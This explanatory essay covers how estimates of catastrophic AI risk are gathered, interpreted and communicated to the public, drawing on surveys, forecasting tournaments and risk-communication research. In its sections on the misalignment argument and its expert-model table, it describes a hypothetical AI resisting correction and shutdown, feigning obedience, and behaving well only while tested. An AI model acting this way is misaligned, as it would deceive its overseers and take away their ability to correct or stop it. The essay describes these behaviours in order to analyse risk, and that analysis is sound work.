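# Communicating estimates of catastrophic AI risk without being heard as hype or advocacy

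## What does a 10% chance of AI catastrophe mean, and who says so?

People who build, study or campaign about artificial intelligence (AI) now often state publicly how likely they think it is to cause a catastrophe, by which most of them mean human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. Such an estimate is informally called p(doom), and it often comes without a time limit or a definition of the outcome. The subject reached a wide public in May 2023, when many well-known AI scientists signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Experts' estimates span almost the full range of probabilities. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance at 99%, with the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. Many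 listeners take such estimates for marketing or lobbying.

### How AI could cause a catastrophe

Most arguments for a high figure rest on misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing goals that its developers and users did not intend. Developers train a modern system by rewarding outputs that score well, and the system can end up pursuing something other than what they wanted. The computer scientist Stuart Russell summarizes the problem as "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". This is a fixable nuisance in a weak system, but it could be much worse in one far more capable than people, because almost any goal is easier to reach for an agent that stays switched on and has more money, computers and influence, an idea called instrumental convergence. Such a system would have reason to resist correction, and to look obedient until resistance could succeed. If it did succeed,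 people would lose control for good. They might also die, because they were in the way or because the system had other uses for what they need to live.

AI researchers don't all accept this argument, and many don't know it. Only 21% of the experts in Field's survey had heard of instrumental convergence. In a larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), 54% of researchers shown a summary of Russell's problem called it very important or among the most important problems in the field. Respondents also estimated the chance that some AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait the median respondent gave less than an even chance, and the catastrophe argument depends heavily on it.

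### What kind of number it is

A p(doom) of 10% is a degree of belief. It can't be calculated from past cases, as the odds of dying in a plane crash are, because there have been no AI catastrophes. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% thinks AI catastrophe is about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten and, to be consistent, should take the two prospects equally seriously. People also use probability this way about elections and court cases. Bad forecasters are usually caught by comparing many forecasts with what happened. For a weather forecaster, one can collect all the days marked 10% and see whether it rained on about a tenth of them. This doesn't work for extinction, which could happen only once and would leave nobody to check the forecast.

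The journalist Amanda Shendruk therefore calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes the academics Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who hold that forecasters of this risk have no special knowledge, evidence or models to make their hunches better than anyone else's. This is a serious objection, and the 10% is not based on any hidden data set, but the objection applies equally to LeCun's zero. Someone who rejects every estimate for lack of data has no grounds for confidence that the risk is small.

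Two people who both say 10% may also have different outcomes in mind. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks had a more than 10% chance of "catastrophic outcomes" by 2030 under business as usual. The threshold for a catastrophe was on the order of a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a financial disaster in which nobody died could qualify. Readers who don't know the threshold could mistake the result for a forecast of near-certain doom.

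The period an estimate covers matters as much. If the risk stayed steady, 10% per decade would add up to about 54% by the end of 2100, while 10% by 2100 would be about 1.4% per decade. The period is also easy to lose when an estimate is repeated. Evan Hubinger, an alignment lead at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that the chance of AI killing all humans was above 10% "within the next decade", but called the risk from present models low, the news site Common Dreams reported. Shendruk quotes the estimate correctly, then a few lines later turns it into a chance of destruction by 2030.

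Some estimates also depend on conditions. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) reports two high estimates from people with experience at the leading companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, reportedly put the risk of extinction at about 50% without naming a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. These figures don't show which of them is more worried, because Williams might think regulation very likely.

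### What surveys and forecasters have found

The figure that newspapers quote most comes from Grace and colleagues, who surveyed 2,778 recent authors at six leading AI conferences and journals in October 2023. The team asked 1,321 of them for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. A minority with very high estimates pulls the mean up, so a campaigner can truthfully quote 16% and a sceptic 5%, but neither figure shows how widely the respondents disagree.

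Other respondents got a version that named human inability to control AI as the cause, and their median was 10%. Oddly, this was higher than the median for AI catastrophe of any kind, which includes loss of control and so can't be less likely. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting, and that answers to several questions changed with the wording. The public's answers can change far more when the question format changes.

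Superforecasters, who have a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts, gave much lower numbers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, superforecasters and specialists estimated the same risks and then tried to change each other's minds. The median domain expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the two groups were further apart on AI than on any other risk, and that few people changed their minds, although the organisers paid for persuasion. The superforecasters' record deserves some weight, but it covers questions that resolve within about two years, and nobody has a record on questions about 2100.

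The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a standing panel of AI experts. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, it asked them to forecast the chance that AI causes the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, an outcome the tournament had also covered. The panel did not estimate the chance of extinction. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results.

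| Median forecast | Outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is slow | Over 10% of people die | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
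| Experts, 2026, if AI progress is rapid | Over 10% of people die | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts surveyed in 2022 gave a 3% chance of AI killing everyone by 2100 and a 12% chance of it killing a tenth of everyone. The experts surveyed in 2026 gave 10% for the second outcome, but only assuming rapid progress, meaning AI by 2030 that can match or beat the best humans at mental and physical work. Expert estimates therefore don't appear to have risen after four years of major advances, though the comparison is loose because different people answered. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026 the average forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from all causes, with AI contributing about 3 percentage points.

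The researchers' 5% estimate comes from an October 2023 survey and may be out of date. Grace and colleagues' respondents thought it would take 22 years before AI had an even chance of proving theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. In October 2026 OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts, and Klainerman cites a *Le Monde* headline in which a mathematician complains that "they have annihilated my field of research". People who misjudged the speed of the technology that badly may also have misjudged its dangers, in either direction. Researchers' views on policy may also have changed. In 2023 about 35% of respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured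 slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two questions differ, so the size of any shift is unknown.

### What the chatbots say

Anyone who asks a chatbot this question will probably get an answer close to 10%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, gave Grace and colleagues' main question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. The models' answers varied a fifth as much as those of the researchers Grace and colleagues had surveyed. The models picked loss of control over AI as the most likely cause in 88% of answers.

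Kauk thinks the models plausibly give back an average of what people have written, further shaped by their developers' training, so counting their answers as 241 further opinions would be a mistake. The survey question and its published results may have been in the training data, 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and the answers are much closer together than independent judgments on this subject are. This account fits less well with the higher figures from more expensive models, which tend to be more capable. The figures rose from about 7% for the cheapest models to 13% for the most expensive, and Kauk leaves open whether any of that rise reflects what the models can detect about their own abilities. A user who consults three chatbots will get the impression of a consensus that does not exist among people.

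### Who answers, and who asks

The results of surveys like this depend heavily on who takes part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard answered a question almost identical to Grace and colleagues'. Before anyone spoke, the median answer was in the 40–60% band. People who choose to attend such an event are not a random sample. A milder form of this problem affects the tournament. About 42% of its experts, compared with 9% of its superforecasters, had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. Around half of the experts also dropped out before the end.

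Grace and colleagues took more care to avoid a skewed sample. They wrote to about 20,000 authors, kept the invitation vague about the survey's subject and offered $50. Only 15% responded, but the team checked whether people's opinions had affected who took part and found no sign of an effect large enough to change the results much.

Some researchers still objected. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, said he had declined to take part because many questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and some required respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform humans at everything. Several questions do include that assumption, among them the one on the long-run effects of such machines and those on how fast technology would advance once they exist, but the extinction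 questions behind the headlines do not. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions did not specify a mechanism. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face suspected that busy senior people ignore such invitations, and noted that the organisers had left out the conferences on AI ethics. Dietterich's best point was that hardly anyone who fills in such a form does a careful risk analysis, and nothing in the survey contradicts it.

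The article also reported that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received funds from backers of effective altruism, and that some researchers suspected the movement had influenced the questions. Katja Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the counterarguments to AI extinction, that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think, and that at least one survey should ask researchers about the risk.

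Open-ended questions get different answers. The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a survey in which over 4,000 AI researchers wrote in their own words what worried them most. Existential threat was not the main answer. This is compatible with the 5%, because a person can put extinction at one in twenty when asked and still worry more about something else. Grace and colleagues' own respondents expressed the most concern about false information.

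### The hype charge and the advocacy charge

The suspicion about AI Impacts' funders is an example of the advocacy charge, the objection that somebody shaped a warning to win support for a policy or movement. Company staff more often face the hype charge, the objection that somebody exaggerated AI's power in a warning in order to sell AI, raise money or win status. Shendruk makes this charge when she writes that if AI insiders warn of extinction, it is a safe bet that "someone's benefiting from the hype". Speakers now expect the hype charge. Jacob Coxon wrote "This is not a marketing stunt" when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, in a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces.

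The charges of hype and advocacy both concern the speaker's motive, which can't settle how large the risk is. Suppose an executive says 10% purely because it makes the product sound powerful. The executive would have said it whatever the danger, so a listener learns nothing about the danger from hearing it. The listener then has good reason to ignore the statement and keep their earlier estimate, which might have been 0.1% or 30%, but no reason to conclude that the risk is zero. The same goes for a campaigner who wants a ban and would name a frightening number in any case.

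## How do experts and the public differ in what they think could go wrong?

To judge an estimate of catastrophic AI risk, a listener needs some idea of how AI could kill people or take control away from them. Psychologists use the term mental model for a person's picture of how a hazard arises, how it does harm and what would prevent it. A speaker and a listener can have very different mental models. Suppose a researcher puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and is thinking of a training process that goes subtly wrong, while the listener is thinking of a robot that becomes angry. The listener may well find 10% absurd because they are judging a different claim from the one the researcher made.

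### The mental models approach

In the early 1990s, four researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman, developed a procedure for finding such mismatches and writing messages that address them. Their basic rule is that a message should tell people what they need to know and don't already know. In *Our Mental Models Approach*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) complain that communicators break this rule all the time. Communicators ask technical experts what the public should hear, show the draft to colleagues who may know very little about the audience, and then blame readers who come away confused or bored.

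The procedure has five steps and starts with an expert model, a diagram of the causes, effects and decisions that specialists consider relevant. Each factor is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another when knowing the first should change a prediction about the second. For example, knowing a patient's age should change a prediction about how severe a case of COVID-19 will be. In *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023), Fischhoff and Kara Morgan advise talking to the audience before drawing the diagram, because the specialists need to know what decisions people face.

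Next, the researchers interview members of the audience, asking open questions about the hazard and using the diagram to make sure the conversation covers every part of it. Interviews show which beliefs people hold but not how common those beliefs are, so the third step is a questionnaire for a larger sample.

The fourth step is to write the message. The researchers have usually found more errors and gaps than a leaflet has room for. In *Development and Evaluation of Communications*, a later chapter of the same book, Morgan and colleagues recommend including the facts that would make the biggest difference to the most readers. The message can leave even a very common gap unfilled if filling it wouldn't change what anyone thinks or does.

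The last step is to test the draft on people like its intended readers. The simplest test is to ask them to say whatever comes to mind as they read. This shows the writers where readers get lost and which sentences they misunderstand. The writers then revise and test again.

### What people believed about radon

The team tried the procedure on radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from soil into houses and can cause lung cancer. Ann Bostrom reports in *Risk Perceptions* (1997) that in 1987, experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public was much more worried about chemical waste and water pollution.

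The interviews showed that people thought radon contaminates a house permanently, like the chemicals at a toxic waste site. In fact, half of any quantity of radon decays in under four days, so the level in a house drops once the gas stops getting in, and homeowners can fix the problem fairly easily. A homeowner who believes the contamination is permanent has little reason to buy a test, because a bad result would only reveal that the house is ruined. An agency that responded by warning people more loudly could make this homeowner even less willing to test.

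Some people also thought radon came mainly from industrial or mining waste, which could stop them from testing for it if they lived nowhere near a mine. By contrast, hardly anyone needs to know which elements radon decays into.

*Designing Risk Communications* (Atman, Bostrom and colleagues, 1994) describes two new brochures based on this work. They contained roughly the same expert facts as a brochure the EPA was already distributing widely, but did better on other criteria for content, structure and organisation. *Evaluating Risk Communications* (Bostrom, Atman and colleagues, 1994) reports a follow-up comparison of all three, in which readers thought aloud, solved problems and took a true-false test that let them say how unsure they were.

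*Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* reviews 12 evaluations of the method, including the radon comparison. In all 12, the message written with the method beat a comparison message on at least some measures, most often knowledge. That is an easy test to pass, because a study with many measures has many chances to find a benefit on one of them. Only five of the 12 studies assigned people to messages at random, and only four tested the message specifically on its intended audience. At least one of the method's four inventors was an author of each of the seven American studies. The reviewers also found about 90 other papers that used the approach but did not test a message. Researchers therefore have plenty of experience with the interviews but rather thin evidence that the messages work better than ordinary ones.

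People made a similar mistake about climate change. Bostrom reports that they often confused global warming with damage to the ozone layer, and that many apparently believed getting rid of spray cans would substantially reduce warming. They supported a measure that would do little about the problem they were worried about. Bostrom also warns that a message that makes a risk seem more severe without explaining how to control it may produce only anxiety. A p(doom) given without explanation is a message of this kind.

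### A rough expert model of misalignment

People can't fix AI misalignment at home the way they can fix radon, so the decisions open to most of them are political, such as which laws to support and which warnings to take seriously. Mayer and Bruine de Bruin (2014), in *The 'Mental Models' Methodology for Developing Communications*, discuss how to adapt the mental models approach to public decisions about emerging technologies.

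The table divides the worried researchers' argument about misalignment into the parts an expert model would need, from training to loss of control. It is only an illustration, and its last column is guesswork that does not come from interviews.

| Part of the model | What worried researchers have in mind | What a lay person may have instead |
|---|---|---|
| Training produces unintended goals | Developers reward outputs that score well, and the system picks up a goal that merely went along with high scores | Probably missing: programmers write the machine's rules, so bad behaviour means a bug or a bad programmer |
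| Unintended goals lead to resistance | Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on | Film image: the machine becomes conscious, resents people and rebels |
| Capability makes resistance effective | The system is good at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers | Film image: robots with guns |
| Oversight catches the problem or misses it | A system that recognises a test may behave well until the test is over | Probably missing: engineers test the product, and somebody can always pull the plug |
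| Companies and governments deploy the system | Competition pushes them to use systems that they can't fully check | Human malice: criminals, dictators or greedy companies use AI to hurt people |
| People lose control | Nobody can correct or stop the systems any more, possibly without any violence | Film image: a war against the machines |

The difference in how experts and the public understand training probably matters most for people's decisions. Someone who thinks programmers write an AI's goals line by line will want decent programmers, and perhaps harsh penalties for bad ones, but will see little point in research on how a well-meaning company can avoid building a system with the wrong goals.

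The belief that somebody can always turn an AI off could matter just as much, since it makes safeguards before release look unnecessary. Communicators should hesitate to list it as a lay error, though, because 35% of the AI experts surveyed in Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

### What people actually say

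The guess about human malice has some support. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults which worried them more, people using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). 52% chose people and 33% chose the agents. Another 2% volunteered that neither would do harm, and 12% had no opinion.

The question made people choose between misuse and AI itself, and someone can be very worried about both, so the result doesn't show that half the country dismisses the danger from AI itself. In the same poll, 73% said they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Some of them may have been thinking of a person with an AI-designed virus, so a campaigner who cites the 73% as public support for the misalignment argument claims more than the poll shows. The public isn't wrong to fear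 misuse, which many experts fear too.

Interviews show more of the reasoning behind such answers. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 study in which Jensen and co-workers interviewed 25 members of the American public and 20 AI experts. Both groups stressed that AI systems reflect the values and biases of the people who make them. They also worried about opaque systems, development for profit and growing inequality. The view that an AI reflects its makers fits many present-day failures, such as biased hiring software. But it makes misalignment harder to grasp, because the argument is that well-intentioned people could still build a system that pursues goals they didn't intend. A listener who thinks the danger lies in the makers' characters will hear a warning about misalignment as accusing AI companies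 of bad intentions, or perhaps as the companies admitting to them.

The evidence for film images is weaker. Brauner and colleagues cite Sanguinetti and Palomo, who analysed headlines and found that news coverage often presents AI as autonomous, opaque and beyond human control. This shows what people read, which may differ from what they believe. When Field asked AI experts for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one answered that people expect AI to become conscious and "try to eliminate humans like many movies". That expert was guessing what other people think, and the mental models approach exists because such guesses are often wrong. Fischhoff and Kara Morgan write that the interviews almost always produce surprises.

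### Experts on average see less risk

Brauner and colleagues also surveyed 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts. They wrote 71 short scenarios, from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat", and asked each person to rate a random 15 on how likely, risky and beneficial they were, and how good or bad overall. The experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did, and saw less risk and more benefit in them. The two groups judged medical diagnosis by AI and criminal use of AI similarly, but disagreed about letting AI decide court cases or make political decisions.

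This is the reverse of the radon case, where the experts were worried and the public wasn't. The average expert in this survey was less worried than the public, so someone who announces a high p(doom) can't claim to be bringing the experts' alarm to a complacent public. But most of the scenarios had nothing to do with extinction, so a person could rate AI as low-risk across the whole set and still give a 10% chance of AI catastrophe.

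Missing knowledge may explain only part of the gap. The experts also gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did when judging whether a scenario was good or bad overall. Formal definitions of risk combine the probability of a harm with its size. In the older research that Bostrom summarises, ordinary people also cared whether a risk was voluntary, familiar and controllable, and whether it could cause a catastrophe or threaten future generations. Almost all of these factors make AI catastrophe seem riskier. A member of the public may therefore call AI riskier than an expert does, even when both would give the same probability, without either being mistaken.

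### Experts also have different mental models

AI experts also disagree among themselves. Field asked 111 of them how far they agreed with nine statements about AI, and their answers fell into two clusters. People in the first cluster see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to believe that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off a misbehaving system, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. People in the second cluster see advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent, more like a new species than a piece of software. They expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and control without anyone designing them in.

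About half of the respondents (51%) expected such drives in sufficiently advanced systems, and 37% thought future AIs would be tools without goals. Many people don't fit neatly into either cluster. For example, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both.

Many of the experts did not know the concepts behind the argument, such as instrumental convergence, the idea that staying switched on helps an AI achieve most goals. In the detailed results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The claim in the survey's abstract that only 21% had heard of it therefore overstates their ignorance.

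Field found that people who knew more about safety research were more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

The evidence that learning about AI safety makes people more worried is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and disagreeing that the risks are overstated was only 0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship programme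 that also funded the survey.

Field tested whether reading the arguments changes experts' minds. Each participant read one of four short texts. These included Stuart Russell's summary of the alignment problem, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, and, as a baseline, a magazine article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Readers rated Russell's text the most convincing. With 87 people spread over four texts, Field could have detected only a large effect, and one short passage can teach little about AI safety. Still, the result doesn't support the hope that sceptical experts will change their minds once somebody explains the idea to them. Superforecasters and AI specialists did not come to agree either, after months of paid argument in a forecasting tournament.

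### Does it matter whether a warning says that AI "thinks"?

Critics of AI hype often blame anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were people. If words like "thinks" and "decides" make readers picture the AI they know from films, anyone who wants an estimate taken seriously should avoid them. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such language on 815 Americans in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*

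Most participants read seven or eight pages about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest, for example, what to watch next). The researchers wrote each set of texts in two versions, one saying that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions on subjects such as who is to blame when AI does harm, whether humans could lose control and whether AI will replace human workers. The wording made little or no difference. The data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other, which was about whether AI will match human teachers.

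So a communicator probably doesn't need to reword every sentence to avoid verbs like "decides". Hou and colleagues point out, though, that years of exposure could have an effect that one sitting didn't, and that even a small effect could matter across a large population.

The other 97 participants read a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. The excerpts compared AI's power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues report Bayes factors of about 147,000 for the effect on society and 37 for safety testing, meaning the data are that many times more probable if opinions changed than if they didn't.

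The figure of 37 is less reliable than it seems, because participants answered different questions about safety testing before and after reading, which may explain some of the change. The question about society was the same both times. This packet also had no control group, so the experiment can't show how much opinions would have changed without the reading, although it is hard to believe that answering a survey twice accounts for a Bayes factor of 147,000.

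The result on loss of control is more interesting for people who warn about misalignment. After reading pages of warnings about catastrophic AI, participants were not clearly more likely to think that humans could lose control. The data were inconclusive. The sample of 97 people may have been too small to reveal an effect, and the questions again differed before and after the reading. But this result is what one would expect if an alarming text mostly changes how people feel about a technology and does little to change their idea of how it could go wrong. Radon warnings could fail in the same way, by frightening homeowners who still thought they could do nothing about it.

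### The charge of condescension

An obvious complaint about this approach is that it treats the public as ignorant. Its users compare what lay people and experts think, assume the experts are technically more accurate, and write a message to close the gap. Ann Bostrom (1997), in *Vaccine Risk Communication*, quotes the legal scholar Sheila Jasanoff's remark that "risk communication" is often a code word for brainwashing by experts or industry. Johnson (1993) objects to treating knowledge and ignorance as two ends of one scale. On such a scale, someone who knows a lot about how companies behave but nothing about machine learning would count as half ignorant.

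The inventors reply that they set out to stop experts from blaming the public, and that the comparison can also reveal experts' mistakes. Fischhoff and Kara Morgan give an example from Kenya, where farmers had rejected a chemical dip that would have made poultry carcasses safer to eat. The farmers understood their market, but the experts didn't know that shoppers were afraid of the chemical and did not want to buy the treated meat. In such cases, the researchers are supposed to add the missing factor to the expert model, and to bring in another specialist if nobody on the team understands it.

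This is a good reply as long as people actually make the corrections. For AI, the experts' model most likely needs correcting on deployment. The interviewees who worried about development for profit may understand deployment better than an engineer whose diagram has twelve nodes for training and one for "company releases model". A communicator who treats talk of greedy companies as a distraction from the real risk would be dismissing a valid concern.

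It can also be hard to tell whether a person has misunderstood an expert or disagrees with one. Bostrom's example is people who say they can feel the electric and magnetic fields when they walk under a power line. This is probably a misconception, since people can feel only fields much stronger than those they meet in daily life, but it sounds like first-hand experience that experts ought to respect. Similarly, somebody who says that the danger comes from companies, not machines, might have missed the argument about misalignment, or might have heard it and found it weak. One of the AI experts in Field's survey said nearly the same thing, naming "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways" as the more pressing risk. An interviewer can find out which it is by asking a follow-up question, but polls usually don't allow for one.

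### An expert model without expert agreement

The lack of consensus among AI experts is a much harder problem. Radon specialists could draw a single diagram because they agreed on the physics. But AI specialists' estimates of catastrophic risk range from near zero to near certainty, so they have no shared standard for deciding which lay beliefs are mistakes.

Some disagreement among experts is normal. Bostrom cites a study in which life scientists judged nuclear power and radioactive waste to be riskier than other scientists did, and university scientists saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants. Despite such disagreement, researchers have applied the mental models approach to nuclear energy and genetically modified food.

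Another advantage of an expert model is that it doesn't need probabilities. Its arrows only need to show what depends on what. Two researchers who put the risk at 1% and 50% can both accept that good oversight makes loss of control less likely, but disagree about how good oversight will be. The diagram helps listeners see what the researchers disagree about, which the numbers alone don't show.

But this doesn't cover the deepest disagreements. A researcher who thinks future AIs will be tools without goals would leave "unintended goals" out of the diagram. Another of Field's respondents thought it was a misconception that catastrophe would come from rogue AI. That person expected it to come from slow damage to society through fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons, and would draw a different diagram from the start. Anyone who publishes one expert model of AI catastrophe and counts every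 departure from it as public ignorance is taking a side in an unresolved dispute while appearing only to describe it, and could fairly be accused of advocacy.

The method can still serve the more modest purpose of checking whether people have understood the argument. Yampolskiy and LeCun disagree about almost everything here, but they could agree that the case for misalignment doesn't require a conscious or hateful machine. Someone who rejects the case because computers have no feelings has misunderstood it. A communicator can correct this misunderstanding without any consensus about the conclusion, provided they identify the disputed steps in the argument and give the sceptics' reasons for doubting them. A fair test would be whether readers can afterwards state both the argument and the best objection to it, whatever they think of the risk.

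Understanding the argument doesn't settle how likely the outcome is. Bostrom notes that a causal account can show that a risk is real, but not which of two real risks is more serious. Two people could draw identical diagrams of how misalignment leads to catastrophe, yet one could put the chance at one in ten and the other at one in ten thousand.

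## How do people understand a small or uncertain probability of disaster?

A person can follow the argument about misalignment and still have no settled idea of how likely a disaster is. The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this problem when it surveyed the public alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It asked 912 college graduates for the percentage probability of human extinction by 2100. The median answer was 5%, and 2% for extinction caused by AI. These answers look reasonable and are close to the tournament experts' 6% and 3%.

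The institute then put the questions to people from the same sample in a different format. It showed them ten examples of probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The median answer was 1 in 15 million for human extinction this century and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI, both lower than the probability given for the newborn becoming president. The first estimate had fallen by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000.

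Probably neither answer is what people really believe. Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely and has to give a percentage may write 1 or 5, because those are small percentages in everyday life. Someone who has just read the odds of a lightning strike or of a newborn becoming president may choose odds of one in millions, because some of the examples were that rare. The institute changed the answer format and added the examples at the same time, so this survey can't show which mattered more. More generally, according to the institute's *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat a very small probability as zero but overestimate it once somebody asks them to think about it.

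A poll finding that the public puts the risk of extinction at 5% may therefore reflect how the question was asked more than what people believe. A campaigner could get a frightening figure by asking for percentages, and a company could get a reassuring one by showing people the lightning example and asking for odds. Verbal answers vary a lot too. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of respondents thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would cause the end of the human race. In a Rethink Priorities survey from the same year, 66% called extinction from AI within ten years "not at all likely". YouGov set no time limit, which may explain much of the difference, but a newspaper could quote either result as what people think. Polls are more useful for tracking change, because if a pollster asks the same question in the same format every year, the format should distort the answers by about the same amount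 each time.

The tournament's organisers did not try the second format on their experts or superforecasters, who had thought about the subject for longer and would probably have changed their estimates less. When Grace and colleagues varied the wording of their question to AI researchers, the median stayed between 5% and 10%, but all the versions asked for a probability in the ordinary way, without examples of rare events. If odds and examples reduced the experts' estimates by a factor even a thousandth as large as the public's, the tournament experts' 3% for AI would become 0.005%.

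### When "50%" means "no idea"

Answers of 50% are also hard to interpret. When researchers asked people for the chance of fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, a surprisingly large number answered exactly 50. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, traced this to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people often use to mean "I have no idea". The excess of 50s disappeared when people chose from a scale with explicit options instead of filling in a blank. In *What Number is “Fifty‐Fifty”?* (2002), Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues examined how to redistribute the excess 50s among the other answers.

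People who answer 50% because they have no idea can badly distort an average. Suppose 20 people out of 100 do this and the other 80 answer 2%. The mean is 11.6%, which doesn't reflect anyone's view. The median is still 2%, so it is the safer figure to report.

People who say "50%" may mean that they don't know, and a follow-up question can reveal this. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012), in *Measuring risk perceptions*, asked 1,020 people to judge their chances of living or dying in the next ten years, and to say whether they had given a good estimate or did not know the chances. An interviewer could ask the same of anyone who says it is fifty-fifty whether humanity survives AI. The 50% is an estimate if the speaker would take an even bet, but a journalist who prints it when the speaker meant "who knows?" is reporting an estimate the speaker never made.

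### What people hear in "unlikely"

A speaker could avoid these problems by using words, but people misread words too. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, uses a fixed scale on which "very unlikely" means a probability below 10% and "very likely" means one over 90%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues have tested how the public reads the scale, and found that people take both phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intends. In one of their studies, people took "very unlikely" to mean 41% on average, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Fordham University, where Budescu works, reports that the vast majority of participants in a study covering 24 countries put "very likely" at around 70%.

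If people read statements about AI in the same way, a sceptic who calls extinction "very unlikely" will sound more worried than a researcher who says 10%. The 41% is only a rough guide to how people understand "very unlikely", though. It is a mean, so people who answered 50 because they had no idea may have raised it. Budescu's team also found that people's readings varied with their politics and their views on climate change, so some may have been giving their own opinion of the claim instead of interpreting the phrase.

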